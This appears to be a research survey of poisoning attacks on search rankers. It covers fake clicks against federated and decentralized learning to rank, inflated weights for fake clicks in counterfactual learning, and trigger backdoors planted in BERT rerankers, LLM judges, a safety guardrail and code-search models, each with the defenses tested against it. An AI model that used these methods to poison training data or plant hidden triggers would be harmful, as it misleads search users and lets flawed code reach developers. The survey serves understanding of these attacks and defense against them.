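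The clients learned with pairwise differentiable gradient descent (PDGD). PDGD samples each ranked list at random, giving documents that score well a better chance of a high position. When a user clicks a result, PDGD treats it as better than the unclicked results the user probably saw. It gives this preference more weight if the ranker had favored the other document, since position bias cannot then explain the click.

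Wang and Zuccon compared two ways to attack this system. In data poisoning, the malicious clients follow the normal training procedure but use false clicks generated from the last row of the table. In model poisoning, they directly alter the weights before sending them.

The damage from poisoned clicks grew with the number of attackers and depended heavily on how honest users behaved. Two malicious clients out of ten were enough to do significant harm when honest users were navigational or informational. With perfect users, losses became considerable only when many clients were malicious. Wang and Zuccon present these results as curves of nDCG@10 during training, without a table of scores.

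A rough calculation suggests why. Let m be the difference between the chances that an honest user clicks a grade 4 result and a grade 0 result. It is 1 for perfect users, 0.9 for navigational users and 0.5 for informational users. For attackers it is −1. If a share s of the clients are malicious, the difference in the pooled clicks is

(1 − s) × m − s

which reaches zero when s = m / (1 + m). That is 50% for perfect users, 47% for navigational users and 33% for informational users. With four malicious clients among ten, the pooled clicks of a federation of informational users therefore favor irrelevant documents. The calculation ignores the middle grades, early stopping and the details of PDGD, but it gives the same order of difficulty as the simulations. Genuine users who click carelessly leave an attacker less to overcome.

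Wang and Zuccon tried two kinds of model poisoning from earlier work on federated learning. "Little is enough" shifts each weight away from the average of the attackers' own honest updates, by an amount small enough to pass as normal variation. It did less damage than poisoned clicks in all but one setting. In the other attack, by Minghong Fang and colleagues, the attackers work out which way the honest clients are moving the ranker and push it the opposite way, as far as a particular defense will allow. This attack harmed defended systems more than poisoned clicks did. It worked best when the attackers could see every honest client's update, but with three or four malicious clients they did about as well using only their own updates.

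A single client can clearly lower the quality of a shared ranker if it doesn't need to avoid detection. In the doctoral thesis *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024), one of ten clients multiplied its weights by −2 before sending them, and the ranker's quality clearly fell on all four datasets. Wang did this to give the client enough influence to test whether the system could later remove that influence.

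### Defenses and their price

The standard defense replaces the server's plain average of updates with a rule that gives unusual updates less influence. Wang and Zuccon tested four such rules.

| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Result against poisoned clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Adopts the one client's model that is closest to its nearest neighbors | Generally good from 20% attackers upward, except on MQ2007 |
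| Multi-Krum | Averages the models that score best on Krum's test | Slightly better than Krum with navigational users, worse with informational ones |
| Trimmed mean | For each weight, drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | Less benefit than Krum at 20–30% attackers |
| Median | For each weight, takes the middle value | About the same as trimmed mean at 20–30% attackers |

None of the rules was reliable with informational users, who click carelessly, when 40% of clients were attackers. In that setting, Krum didn't help on MSLR-WEB10k, and trimmed mean and median failed too. Honest updates from careless clickers differ so much that a malicious update doesn't stand out. Krum, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean also require the number of malicious clients as an input, and the simulation gave them the true number.

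When one client in ten was an attacker, the defenses were mostly not worth using, because the attack did little harm and the defenses themselves could make the ranker worse. Wang and Zuccon ran the defenses with no attackers and found that on MSLR-WEB10k, Krum and median produced a worse ranker than plain averaging. They also warn about trimmed mean in the study's summary. Krum does worse because ten honest clients together learn from 50 searches per round, and Krum keeps only what one client learned from five. An operator who cannot tell whether an attack is under way therefore has to choose between a small but certain loss from using a defense and a possible large loss from going without one.

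### Removing the server

Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, ran similar attacks on a network without a server. Each of 100 participants trained its own ranker and, after every search, sent it to seven others chosen at random, who merged it with theirs. Twenty participants were malicious. The table shows the honest participants' average nDCG@10 after 30,000 searches on WEB30K, a larger version of the Microsoft dataset, with perfect users. In the last column, the attackers know the victim's ranker, train it on one search and send back a version that has moved ten times as far in the opposite direction.

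| Defense | Poisoned clicks | "Little is enough" | Reversed training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.219 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| FLTrust | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.317 |
| RankGuard | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.392 |

For comparison, participants who could identify and reject every malicious ranker scored 0.415, and those who never exchanged rankers scored 0.326. Without a defense, joining the network was therefore much worse than training alone. Poisoned clicks were the most damaging attack here, although they require no knowledge of the victim. They also lowered the score on the other datasets, from 0.464 to 0.147 on MQ2007, from 0.712 to 0.443 on Yahoo's data and from 0.565 to 0.004 on Istella's.

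The rough calculation above would not predict a collapse with only 20% attackers and perfect users. One possible reason for the collapse is that a malicious participant in a network without a server never has to restart from a healthy ranker, so its errors can accumulate. A federated server returns every client to the shared ranker after five searches, which limits how far a malicious client can move from it. How the training is organized may therefore matter as much as the number of fake clicks.

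The table also includes a defense that made an attack more damaging. Under "little is enough", trimmed mean scored 0.192, compared with 0.245 for no defense. The attack hides malicious weights within the normal range, so the trimming can discard honest values and keep the malicious ones.

FLTrust and RankGuard avoid this problem because they do not look for outliers. Both test updates against the participant's own click history, the one record that a remote attacker cannot easily corrupt. FLTrust accepts an update only if it points in broadly the same direction as an update trained on the participant's clicks. RankGuard, which Gregoriadis and colleagues designed, replays the participant's past searches and checks whether the incoming ranker explains the clicks better than the current one, after correcting for position bias. The larger and more certain the improvement, the more of the incoming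 ranker it adopts.

RankGuard is vulnerable if that history leaks. Gregoriadis and colleagues built an attack in which the attacker knows the victim's ranker and all of the victim's past clicks, and uses them to craft a harmful ranker that will pass the test. After 17,500 searches, RankGuard scored only 0.28. When each test used a fresh random 20% of the history, the attacker could no longer predict the outcome, and the score rose above 0.4. Even then, the defense overcame the attack only after participants had made roughly 80 to 150 searches each.

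A search company that trains one ranker on everyone's clicks has no equivalent of this private record, because its log mixes clicks from genuine and fake users. It would need a separate group of trusted users to provide one.

### Steering a ranker toward a goal

Filip Radlinski wrote about malicious noise in clickthrough data in 2007, before any of these systems existed. But there are still few experiments in which the attacker has a more specific goal than general damage.

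In a University of Virginia master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, Bamrara (2021) attacked dueling bandit gradient descent, an early and widely studied method of online learning. The method makes a small random change to the ranker's weights, mixes the results of the old and new versions into one list, and moves toward the new version if its results attract more clicks. The attacker changes users' feedback to pull the ranker toward the attacker's own goal. Bamrara designed two such attacks, a "naive intersection attack" and a "frequency attack", and concluded that dueling bandit gradient descent is not robust against them.

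The method looks easy to attack because each step compares two versions on only a few clicks, so one fake click may decide which version wins. PDGD has largely replaced it. Wang and Zuccon describe PDGD as more resilient to noise, but a method that tolerates random mistakes may still be vulnerable to an attacker who chooses where to click.

Nobody appears to have published an attack that promotes a chosen document in a federated ranker or plants a backdoor in one. Wang and Zuccon, Wang's thesis, and Gregoriadis and colleagues all studied general damage to these rankers. Fake users have, however, implanted triggers in recommendation systems.

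### One fake click that counts as ten

Many companies prefer to train a new ranker on a stored click log rather than let the live ranker update itself. Counterfactual learning to rank corrects the log's position bias by estimating what users would have clicked if the results had been in a different order.

The basic method is inverse propensity weighting, where a position's propensity is the chance that a user examines it. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) train a ranker S to minimize

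(1/n) × Σ rank(d under S) / pₖ

The sum covers every click in a log of n searches. Here d is the clicked document, k is the position where the user saw it, and pₖ is the propensity of that position. Each click counts toward ranking its document higher, with a weight of 1/pₖ.

Suppose users examine position ten 10% of the time and always click a relevant result that they examine. A relevant document shown there 1,000 times gets about 100 clicks. Each one counts as ten, for a total weight of 1,000, which is what the document would have earned in a position that everyone examines. The chance of examination cancels out:

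p × (1/p) = 1 per showing

A fake user does not examine position ten 10% of the time. The fake user goes straight to it and clicks, so the p at the front becomes 1 and the result is

1 × (1/0.1) = 10 per fake click

The correction assumes that nine other people would have clicked if they had looked, and for a fake click those people do not exist.

A hypothetical query with 1,000 genuine searches shows how much this helps an attacker. A relevant document in first place, which everyone examines, gets 1,000 clicks with a weight of one each. An irrelevant document in tenth place is examined by 100 users, of whom 10% click by mistake, so it gets ten clicks with a weight of ten each, for a total of 100. Fake clicks on the irrelevant document also have a weight of ten, so the attacker needs 90 of them to make up the difference of 900. If every click counted equally, the attacker would need 990.

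Clipping is the usual remedy for extreme weights. It replaces any propensity below a threshold τ with τ, so no click can have a weight above 1/τ. The table shows the same example with different thresholds.

| Threshold τ | Weight of a click in tenth place | Fake clicks needed for a tie | Credit that a relevant document in tenth place receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 190 | 50% |
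| 0.5 | 2 | 490 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 990 | 10% |

Clipping forces the attacker to use more clicks, but it also takes the same proportion of credit away from good documents that the old ranker placed too low. At τ = 1, the full position bias returns. Clipping also limits only the weight of each click, not the number of clicks. Capping each user's total contribution would address that more directly, but an attacker with enough accounts could still get past either defense.

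In practice, programmers choose the threshold to reduce random error, without an attacker in mind. Joachims and colleagues chose theirs by testing candidates on a held-out part of the click log, which an attacker could have poisoned as well. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) sets it at 10/√N, where N is the number of logged interactions. That is 0.1 for 10,000 interactions, which would leave the example unchanged, and 0.01 for a million, which would let a click have a weight of up to 100.

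The figure of 10% is realistic enough. In their main simulations, Joachims and colleagues set the propensity of position k to 1/k, which gives 10% for tenth place. When they measured propensities on a working search engine for scientific articles, the lowest was about 0.12, so the largest weight was about eight. These weights assume the position-based model. *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models* (2024) points out that the weights do not represent users who follow the cascade model, for whom other researchers have derived different weights.

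The example also assumes that the ranker can reorder one query without affecting the rest. A ranker that scores documents by their features has to change its weights to raise the irrelevant document, which may conflict with what it learned from thousands of other queries. The attack could therefore need many more than 90 fake clicks, or fewer if the two documents have nearly the same features.

Attackers cannot use one tactic from the bandit proofs here, suppressing a rival by viewing it without clicking, because the formula above counts only clicks and ignores sessions without any. Newer "doubly robust" methods make this tactic possible again. They predict how many clicks each document should get and correct the prediction by the difference from the logged clicks, so an unclicked showing counts against the document.

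Nobody appears to have tested the attack by poisoning part of a click log and training a counterfactual ranker on it. Joachims and colleagues proved that, given enough data, random mistaken clicks do not change which ranker comes out best, as long as users are more likely to click a relevant result they examine than an irrelevant one. In simulation, their method kept its advantage over uncorrected training even when 59.8% of all clicks were on irrelevant documents. But the proof assumes that users are equally likely to click any irrelevant document they examine, so that the mistakes cancel out when two rankings are compared. An attacker who clicks one chosen document violates that assumption.

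### Reversing every click

The experiment closest to a poisoned log is more extreme, because Gupta and colleagues reversed the behavior of every user to test what happens to counterfactual methods when their assumptions fail. A result that a normal user would click with probability P received a click with probability 1 − P. They simulated clicks on lists of five results from the Yahoo, Istella and WEB30K datasets. The lists came from a ranker trained on 3% of the labeled queries, which stood in for a company's existing system.

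They compared two methods meant to prevent a new ranker from being worse than the old one. Their safe version of doubly robust learning penalizes the new ranker for showing users different documents from the old one, but relaxes the penalty as clicks accumulate, on the assumption that more data makes the estimates more reliable. With reversed clicks, the estimates instead converged on the wrong answer as the log grew, and quality fell drastically, whatever the strength of the penalty.

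The other method, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), makes no assumption about users. It stops rewarding the new ranker for moving a document once the move passes a fixed limit. At one setting, the new ranker gets no extra reward for moving a document above sixth place if the old ranker put it eighth. Across the fixed limits tested, quality fell by at most about 12% on Yahoo's data, 10% on WEB30K and 20% on Istella's.

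This protection restricts good changes as much as bad ones. The tightest limit kept quality from falling below the old ranker's after about 400 queries, but only by keeping the old order. Gupta and colleagues got the best results in their tests with honest users by loosening the limit in proportion to the number of interactions. After 10,000 interactions, that version allows a document's weight in the ranking to change by a factor of up to 100, which restricts very little. An attacker who kept clicking would probably get past it, so an operator who expects hostile clicks would have to keep the limit fixed and accept slower improvement.

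## Backdoors trained into passage rerankers

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a reranker by corrupting the labeled examples used to train it. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor into a passage reranker, which then ranked the attacker's passage first for 96.9% of test queries. This appears to be the only published experiment of its kind, and the paper gives it one paragraph and one small table. The paper's other experiments, on language models that grade answers, show much more about what such an attack requires.

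### Adding a trigger to the training data

A training example for a pointwise reranker consists of a question, a passage and a label, 1 for relevant or 0 for irrelevant. The attacker takes an irrelevant passage, adds a trigger such as the rare token "cf", and changes the label to 1. For example, a passage on road-bridge traffic, paired with a question about the Tay Bridge collapse, would begin with "cf" and be labeled relevant. The attacker does this for many unrelated questions and puts the examples back into the dataset. The developer then trains the reranker as usual. Later, the attacker adds "cf" to a false passage and gets it into the collection.

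The training loss is an ordinary one. *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval* (2019) trains a reranker based on BERT, a language model from Google, with cross-entropy. For a score s between 0 and 1 and a label y, the cross-entropy is

ℓ(s, y) = −log s if y = 1, and −log(1 − s) if y = 0

Adapted to a reranker, the objective that Tong and colleagues write down for backdoor training is

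loss = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(s(q, d), y) + (1/M) × Σ ℓ(s(q, d + t), 1)

The first sum is over N clean examples and the second is over M poisoned ones, where d + t is a passage with the trigger added. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoors in language models, also splits the objective into clean and poisoned terms.

This formula gives the two averages equal weight. If a tenth of the data is poisoned, each poisoned example counts nine times as much as a clean one. Only an attacker who runs the training can arrange that. When the attacker merely slips examples into someone else's dataset, every example counts the same:

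loss = 0.9 × (average clean loss) + 0.1 × (average poisoned loss)

A tenth can still be enough, because a reranker learns most from the examples it gets wrong. If it already gives the traffic passage a score of 0.03, the passage with its true label adds −log 0.97, or about 0.03, to the loss. With the trigger and the false label, it adds −log 0.03, or about 3.5, more than a hundred times as much.

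### Why ordinary searches can look normal

The poisoned passages cover different subjects and share only the trigger, so the easiest way for training to reduce their loss is to attach a high score to the trigger itself. A simplified reranker shows the effect:

score = σ(r + b × t)

Here r is the evidence of relevance in the text, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and b is the weight that training gives the trigger. In the Tay Bridge example, r is about −3.5 for the traffic passage (a score of 0.03) and about 3.5 for the account of the night of the collapse (0.97). If b is above 7, the trigger lifts the traffic passage into first place. For any passage without the trigger, t is 0, so the score doesn't change.

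A neural network can learn something similar to a separate term for the trigger. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) examined an encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors, with a backdoor planted by an attacker. In the sentence "I love the cf music", the position that the model uses to classify the text attended strongly to "cf" in the last four layers, which it never did in a clean encoder.

A triggered passage gets the same "relevant" label in training as a genuinely relevant one. It can still rank higher because the trigger predicts that label more reliably than any real evidence does. A passage that seems to answer the question is sometimes labeled 0 because annotators miss some relevant passages, but a passage containing the trigger "cf" is almost always labeled 1. The reranker therefore learns to give the triggered passage a score closer to 1.

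The backdoor also activates on ordinary text that happens to contain the trigger. The BERT version that Tong and colleagues used converts everything to lowercase, so "CF", a common abbreviation for cystic fibrosis, becomes the trigger "cf". A medical search engine with this backdoor might rank passages about cystic fibrosis at the top of unrelated results, and somebody would probably notice.

### The reranker experiment in BadJudge

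Tong and colleagues trained BERT-base on 200,000 MS MARCO passages after adding "cf" to 10% of them. They tested the reranker on 6,980 queries.

| Row | MRR@10 | First place | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.226 | 0.687% | 3.13% | 6.81% |
| Poison | 0.205 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The paper does not report how the labels were set for this experiment, how the candidates for each query were chosen, or what exactly the clean row is. The columns must track different passages, because the clean row has an MRR@10 of 0.226 but a top-ten share of only 0.068. If both tracked the same passage, MRR@10 could not exceed the share of queries with a hit in the top ten, since a hit adds at most 1 and a miss adds 0. Most likely, the percentages track the attacker's passage and MRR tracks the passage that annotators marked as relevant.

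The clean percentages are close to chance for a list of 150 passages, where a random passage would come first 0.67% of the time, reach the top five 3.3% of the time and reach the top ten 6.7% of the time. The standard MS MARCO task supplies about a thousand BM25 candidates per query, according to *An Updated Duet Model for Passage Re-ranking* (2019), which would lower those chances to 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. Either Tong and colleagues used shorter lists or their planted passages were somewhat better than the average candidate. Either way, the trigger lifted passages that normally had little chance of coming first.

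The clean row could describe a reranker trained without poison, or the poisoned reranker ranking passages without the trigger. If it describes a separate reranker, the backdoor lowered ordinary ranking quality by about 9%, from an MRR of 0.226 to 0.205. If it describes the same reranker, the table doesn't show how poisoning affected ordinary quality. Tong and colleagues probably did not count the planted passage when they computed MRR, because a passage that takes first place in 97% of lists pushes the relevant one down a place, and that alone would bring an MRR of 0.226 below 0.20.

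The success rate has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, since it was measured on 6,980 queries. But it was measured for only one model, one trigger and one poisoning rate.

### What happens without control of the labels

The larger experiments in *BadJudge* use "LLM-as-a-judge", in which one language model grades the answers of another. Tong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B as the judge, using 100,000 graded answers, to give scores from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model, the adversary's, to put the trigger into every answer. Its answers to 80 test prompts were poor, with an average score of about 1.6 from GPT-4o-mini, which served as a reference. An attack counted as successful when the poisoned judge gave an answer 5 out of 5.

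Tong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the judge's training data. With minimal access, the attacker controls only text, for example by buying an expired web domain that a dataset still links to. With partial access, the attacker controls both text and labels, as a malicious annotator does. With full access, the attacker also chooses which examples to poison, as someone who publishes a ready-trained model can. The table shows the share of answers that received the top score before and after poisoning, at a 10% poisoning rate.

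| Access | Rare word ("cf") | Biblical style | Unusual sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (text) | 0% → 1.25% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Partial (text and labels) | 0% → 25% | 13.8% → 85% | 0% → 10% |
| Full (text, labels and choice of examples) | 0% → 93.8% | 5% → 62.5% | 5% → 87.5% |

When the attacker didn't control the labels, the best of the three triggers earned the top score for one answer out of 80. The rare word still raised the average score from 1.31 to 2.33, while the other two triggers slightly lowered it. Tong and colleagues report this rise of about one point on a five-point scale as the 20% inflation for web poisoning.

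In the minimal setting, they took a random tenth of the data and added the trigger only to answers that already had the top score. Since the five scores were equally common, this poisoned about 2% of the examples. The attack probably failed because the judge learns little about the trigger from a good answer that already has a high score. In the Tay Bridge example, adding "cf" to the account of the night of the collapse, which already scores 0.97, would contribute only 0.03 to the loss. The small number of poisoned examples cannot explain the failure, because in another experiment an attacker with full access got the top score for 67.5% of answers with a 2% poisoning rate.

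An attacker who can only post text may have even less success against a reranker. Most passages in a training set are irrelevant to the question they are paired with, so if annotators label the attacker's passages correctly, the reranker could learn that "cf" is a sign of irrelevance. To avoid this, the attacker would have to write passages that answer the questions and hope that annotators choose them. However, *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a backdoor for first-stage retrievers that leaves the labels correct.

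The difference between partial and full access is harder to explain. When an attacker poisons random examples, a fifth of them already have the top score, so about 8% of the data ends up with changed labels. That should be enough, yet the rare word succeeded only 25% of the time, and the biblical style did better with partial access than with full access. With only 80 prompts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and separate training runs may differ by more. The table is therefore weak evidence about how the triggers compare, though it is good evidence that labels matter.

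An attacker who publishes a finished reranker does not need anyone else's dataset and can choose every label. The developer who downloads it has little protection. *DisarmRAG* (2025), a study of poisoned retrievers, notes that safetensors, a common file format for model weights, protects against hidden program code but not against harmful behavior in the weights.

### Lower poisoning rates and other triggers

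Twenty thousand altered passages would be hard to add to a dataset unnoticed. Tong and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates on the judge, with full access and the rare word, but not on the reranker. The last column shows how often the judge's score for a normal answer exactly matched GPT-4o-mini's. Before poisoning, the scores matched 45% of the time.

| Poisoning rate | Top scores before | Top scores after | Agreement on normal answers after |
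|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 76.3% | 22.5% |
| 2% | 0% | 67.5% | 23.75% |
| 5% | 0% | 95% | 35% |
| 10% | 3.75% | 95% | 45% |
| 20% | 0% | 97.5% | 27.5% |

Poisoning 1% of the data produced most of the effect. In the reranker experiment, 1% would be 2,000 passages, but an attack that works on a judge with 7 billion parameters may not work on BERT-base, which has about 110 million. At a poisoning rate of 10%, two other judges, based on Qwen and Llama 3, gave the top score to 90% and 78.75% of the adversary's answers, respectively.

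The results in the last column would make the attack harder to hide. At a poisoning rate of 1%, agreement on normal answers fell by half, and it followed no clear pattern as the rate rose. The main text of *BadJudge* reports figures more favorable to the attacker for what seems to be the same experiment, with 81.2% success at a 1% rate and a drop of only about five points in agreement. The paper's test on a guardrail, a model that blocks harmful prompts, is a clearer example of a hidden backdoor. Poisoning raised the share of harmful prompts the guardrail passed as safe from 45% to 82.9%, while its accuracy on clean data stayed at 92.7%.

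A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one, which is the same task as pairwise reranking. With full access, the rare-word trigger raised the adversary's win rate from 22.5% to 95%. The biblical and syntactic triggers failed even with full access, leaving win rates of 10% and 6.25%, lower than before the attack. The successful attack was easy to notice because the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on normal comparisons fell from 78.75% to 53.8%, little better than chance.

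Tong and colleagues also moved the trigger, "cf", to other parts of the judge's prompt. The judge gave the top score to 93.75% of answers when the trigger was in the answer, and to 60% when it was in the instruction that the answer responds to. In a reranker, the instruction corresponds to the user's question. A pointwise reranker reads the question with every candidate, so a trigger in the question alone could raise all the scores without favoring any passage. To promote one passage, the attacker would have to train the reranker to respond to a word in the question combined with a mark in the passage.

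Another version of the attack taught the judge to give triggered answers the lowest score. With partial access and the rare word, the share of answers that received the lowest score rose from 63.7% to 96.2%. Nobody appears to have tried this on a reranker, but it would let an attacker push an accurate passage down the ranking by adding the trigger to it, for example by editing a public wiki.

### A weak reranker and a conspicuous trigger

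The reranker in *BadJudge* was poor even before any backdoor, if the clean row describes a clean model. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) used the same BERT-base model to raise MRR@10 on the MS MARCO development queries from 0.167, the score of the initial BM25 ranking, to 0.347. A reranker at 0.226 achieves only about a third of that improvement. *Composable NLP Workflows for BERT-based Ranking and QA System* (2025) reports a similar 0.34 for a BERT reranker on 1,000 queries.

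Too little training data is a likely cause. For comparison, the pairwise and listwise models in *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026), which have up to a billion parameters, learn from 100,000 queries, each with one relevant and ten irrelevant passages. That is 1.1 million passages, more than five times as many as in *BadJudge*.

A weak reranker may make the attack look easier than it is. If the reranker rarely gives relevant passages very high scores, a triggered passage has little competition for first place. A well-trained reranker would score the best passages near 1, and a triggered passage would have to outscore them. But a more capable model might also learn the trigger from fewer examples, as the larger judges did at 1%. Only an experiment on a strong reranker could show which effect is larger.

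The trigger is also easy to see. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) argues that perplexity filtering can easily catch "cf" at the start of a text. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and a stray "cf" raises it. When Tong and colleagues tried ONION, a perplexity filter, on the judge, it flagged 93.75% of the triggered answers but also 82.5% of the normal ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but might miss more triggers. A search operator can tolerate some false alarms, because deleting a suspicious word before reranking does less harm than rejecting a whole passage.

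Rewriting a passage in an unusual style or structure hides the trigger better but can damage the text. In one example from *BadJudge*, the biblical version of advice about two quarreling teachers includes a call for them to "put on the whole armour of God". A passage rewritten like that might no longer persuade a reader or match the question well enough for the retriever to find it. The reranker test did not include style or structure triggers.

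The test also started with the planted passage already among the candidates and ended before a language model generated an answer, so the 96.9% measures only the reranking step, not how often a planted passage leads to a false answer. However, Yang and colleagues found that existing poisoning attacks on RAG systems mostly fail when the system has a reranker fine-tuned only on benign data, and a backdoor could remove this protection.

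### Repairing the model by averaging

Tong and colleagues recommend model merging, which combines two models by averaging their weights:

θ = α × θ_A + (1 − α) × θ_B, with α = 0.5

Tong and colleagues merged two poisoned judges, one that scores single answers and one that compares pairs. Merging requires that both models started from the same base model, so that each weight has a counterpart. The table shows how the merged model and two other defenses performed at scoring single answers when the attacker had full access and used a rare word as the trigger.

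| Defense | Top scores for the adversary | Agreement on normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 45% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 75% | 25% |
| Further training on clean data | 6.25% | 35% |
| Merging | 0% | 53.8% |

Merging also lowered the adversary's average score from 4.9 to 1.62, close to the 1.51 it had before the attack. Merging worked much less well when the merged model compared pairs, where the adversary's win rate fell from 95% to 58.8%. In the minimal-access setting, merging raised the adversary's win rate from 31.2% to 46.2%.

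On a conference poster, Tong and colleagues attribute the repair to randomness in training, which puts the backdoor in different weights in each model, so averaging the models dilutes it. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why dilution removed one backdoor completely and left the other more than half effective. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive merging, as described in a 2024 paper by Jinghuai Zhang and colleagues that *BadJudge* cites.

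They report no merging test on the reranker. In the simplified reranker from above, suppose the trigger has a weight of b = 10, and the developer averages the model with a clean one that gives the trigger no weight. The merged weight is 5, and the triggered traffic passage now scores σ(−3.5 + 5), or about 0.82, which drops it from first to third in the Tay Bridge list. A test that counted only first places would make the repair look complete, although the passage would still be in the top five and reach the language model. If both models had learned the same trigger from the same dataset, averaging might not reduce its weight at all.

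Further training on clean data may be more practical. Yang and colleagues describe fine-tuning a reranker on one's own documents as standard practice, so a developer who downloads a backdoored reranker may weaken the backdoor without knowing it exists. The judge result supports this, but nobody appears to have measured the effect on a reranker.

### Rerankers built on language models

No other experiment on backdoored passage rerankers seems to have been published, and none on the large language models that now rerank passages in pairs or lists. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on LLM judges. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that the same mechanism can grade finished systems or work inside one as a reranker. A pairwise reranker differs from the pairwise judge in *BadJudge* mainly in comparing passages instead of answers, so a rare-word backdoor would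 probably work there too if the attacker controlled the labels.

Backdoors also work in other models that score or select text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, and *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) plants a trigger in a recommender built on a language model. These results make a backdoored language-model reranker plausible, but they don't include a success rate for attacks on rerankers.

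Listwise reranking least resembles anything that has been tested. The attacker would have to train the model to put the triggered passage's number first, wherever the passage appears in the prompt. With a sliding window, the model would have to do this again in each window as the passage moved up the list. If it succeeded 95% of the time in each of nine windows, and a single failure kept the passage from moving further up, the passage would reach the top only 63% of the time.

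## Backdoors in code search and recommendation rankers

Researchers have tested backdoors more thoroughly in code search than in passage reranking. In code search, a developer types a description such as "read a file and return its contents", and a ranker orders functions from public repositories by how well they match it. If an attacker gets a flawed function to the top, developers may copy it into their own software. The trigger in these attacks has two parts, one in the query and one in the code, unlike the trigger in *BadJudge*.

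### A trigger in two parts

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *You See What I Want You to See*, planted the first backdoors of this kind. The attacker picks a target word that developers often search for, such as "file", and a small pattern to put in the code. Wan and colleagues used a few lines that log a test message, inside a loop that never runs, so the function behaves as before. The attacker also hides a flaw in the same function. One example in the paper never closes a file it opened, and another passes user input straight to the operating system.

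The ranker should promote the function only when the query contains "file" and the code contains the logging lines. In simplified form:

change in score = a(q) × t(d)

Here t(d) is 1 if the code d contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and a(q) depends on the query q. If the trigger is in the passage alone, like "cf" in *BadJudge*, a(q) is large for every query. With a paired trigger, a(q) is large only for queries that contain the target word. A bi-encoder can learn the product a(q)t(d) without encoding the query and the code together, because each factor depends on only one of them.

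Pairing makes a backdoor harder to notice, because the flawed function rises in the rankings only when someone asks about files, but it also means the attacker reaches fewer people. In CodeSearchNet, the dataset used in all the code-search experiments below, about 6% of descriptions contain "file".

The attack doesn't need false labels either. CodeSearchNet pairs each function with its own comment, which stands in for a query. Wan and colleagues added the logging lines to functions whose comments contain "file" and left the comments unchanged, so every poisoned pair was still a correct match. Training raises a function's score for its own comment and lowers it for other comments. Since functions with the trigger are correct matches only for comments containing "file", the ranker can learn to treat the trigger as a sign of a match for those queries. For all other queries, these functions are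 wrong answers, so a(q) should become negative.

### Three rankers and one target word

Wan and colleagues trained three rankers on about 410,000 Python functions. In the strongest version of the attack, every function whose comment contained "file" carried the trigger. For each test query, they took a function from the middle of the ranking, added the trigger and recorded its new rank. The table shows the average normalized rank (position divided by list length), where lower is better for the attacker.

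| Ranker | Rank for "file" queries | Rank for other queries | Reached top five for "file" | MRR on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 50.4% → 4.4% | 47.9% → 82.7% | 73.0% | 0.191 → 0.164 |
| Transformer | 48.9% → 7.9% | 46.7% → 67.5% | 5.2% | 0.578 → 0.577 |
| CodeBERT | 43.8% → 29.1% | 45.4% → 53.0% | 0% | 0.929 → 0.918 |

For queries without the target word, the trigger pushed functions down the list, as a negative a(q) would predict.

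The attack worked best on BiRNN, an older type of neural network that was the worst of the three rankers at finding the right function even before the attack. CodeBERT, which Microsoft pretrained on a large collection of code and text, was the best ranker and the hardest to manipulate, but its resistance varied with the target word. When the target was "data" instead of "file", the average rank fell to 13.8%, though still no function reached the top five.

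BiRNN's MRR fell by 14%, which Wan and colleagues do not consider significant. The drop may be due to chance differences between training runs, since a version of the trigger with randomly varied wording left MRR unchanged.

The share of poisoned functions matters more than the average ranks suggest. BiRNN put only 11% of the test functions in the top five when three-quarters of the "file" functions carried the trigger instead of all of them, and 3% when half did. Wan and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes poisoned code on GitHub and uses fake accounts to make the repository look popular. Such an attacker cannot edit other people's functions, so to supply three-quarters of the "file" functions, they would have to publish three for every clean one, or more than 75,000 in a dataset of this size.

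### Hiding the trigger in a name

*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes BadCode, an attack whose trigger is a few letters added to the name of a function or variable, so that "function()" might become "function_aux()". This is harder to spot than a block of pointless logging code. In one example, a function with a known denial-of-service flaw rose from 13th place to first for a query about checking whether a web address is valid.

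The choice of letters makes a large difference. Sun and colleagues start with fragments that are common in code about the target word and discard those that are also common for other target words. For "file", this leaves fragments such as "rb" and "wb", which Python programmers use to open files for reading or writing binary data. Four of the selected fragments moved functions from the middle of CodeBERT's ranking to an average of 21% of the way down. Random fragments moved them only to 45%, and frequent fragments that "file" shares with other words only to 49%.

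The study's headline figure is better, at 11%, averaged over three target words ("file", "data" and "return") and two rankers, based on CodeBERT and CodeT5. For CodeBERT, Sun and colleagues used the best of five fragments for each word, and the average over all 15 fragments was 18%. An attacker could make the same selection by training a few test models first.

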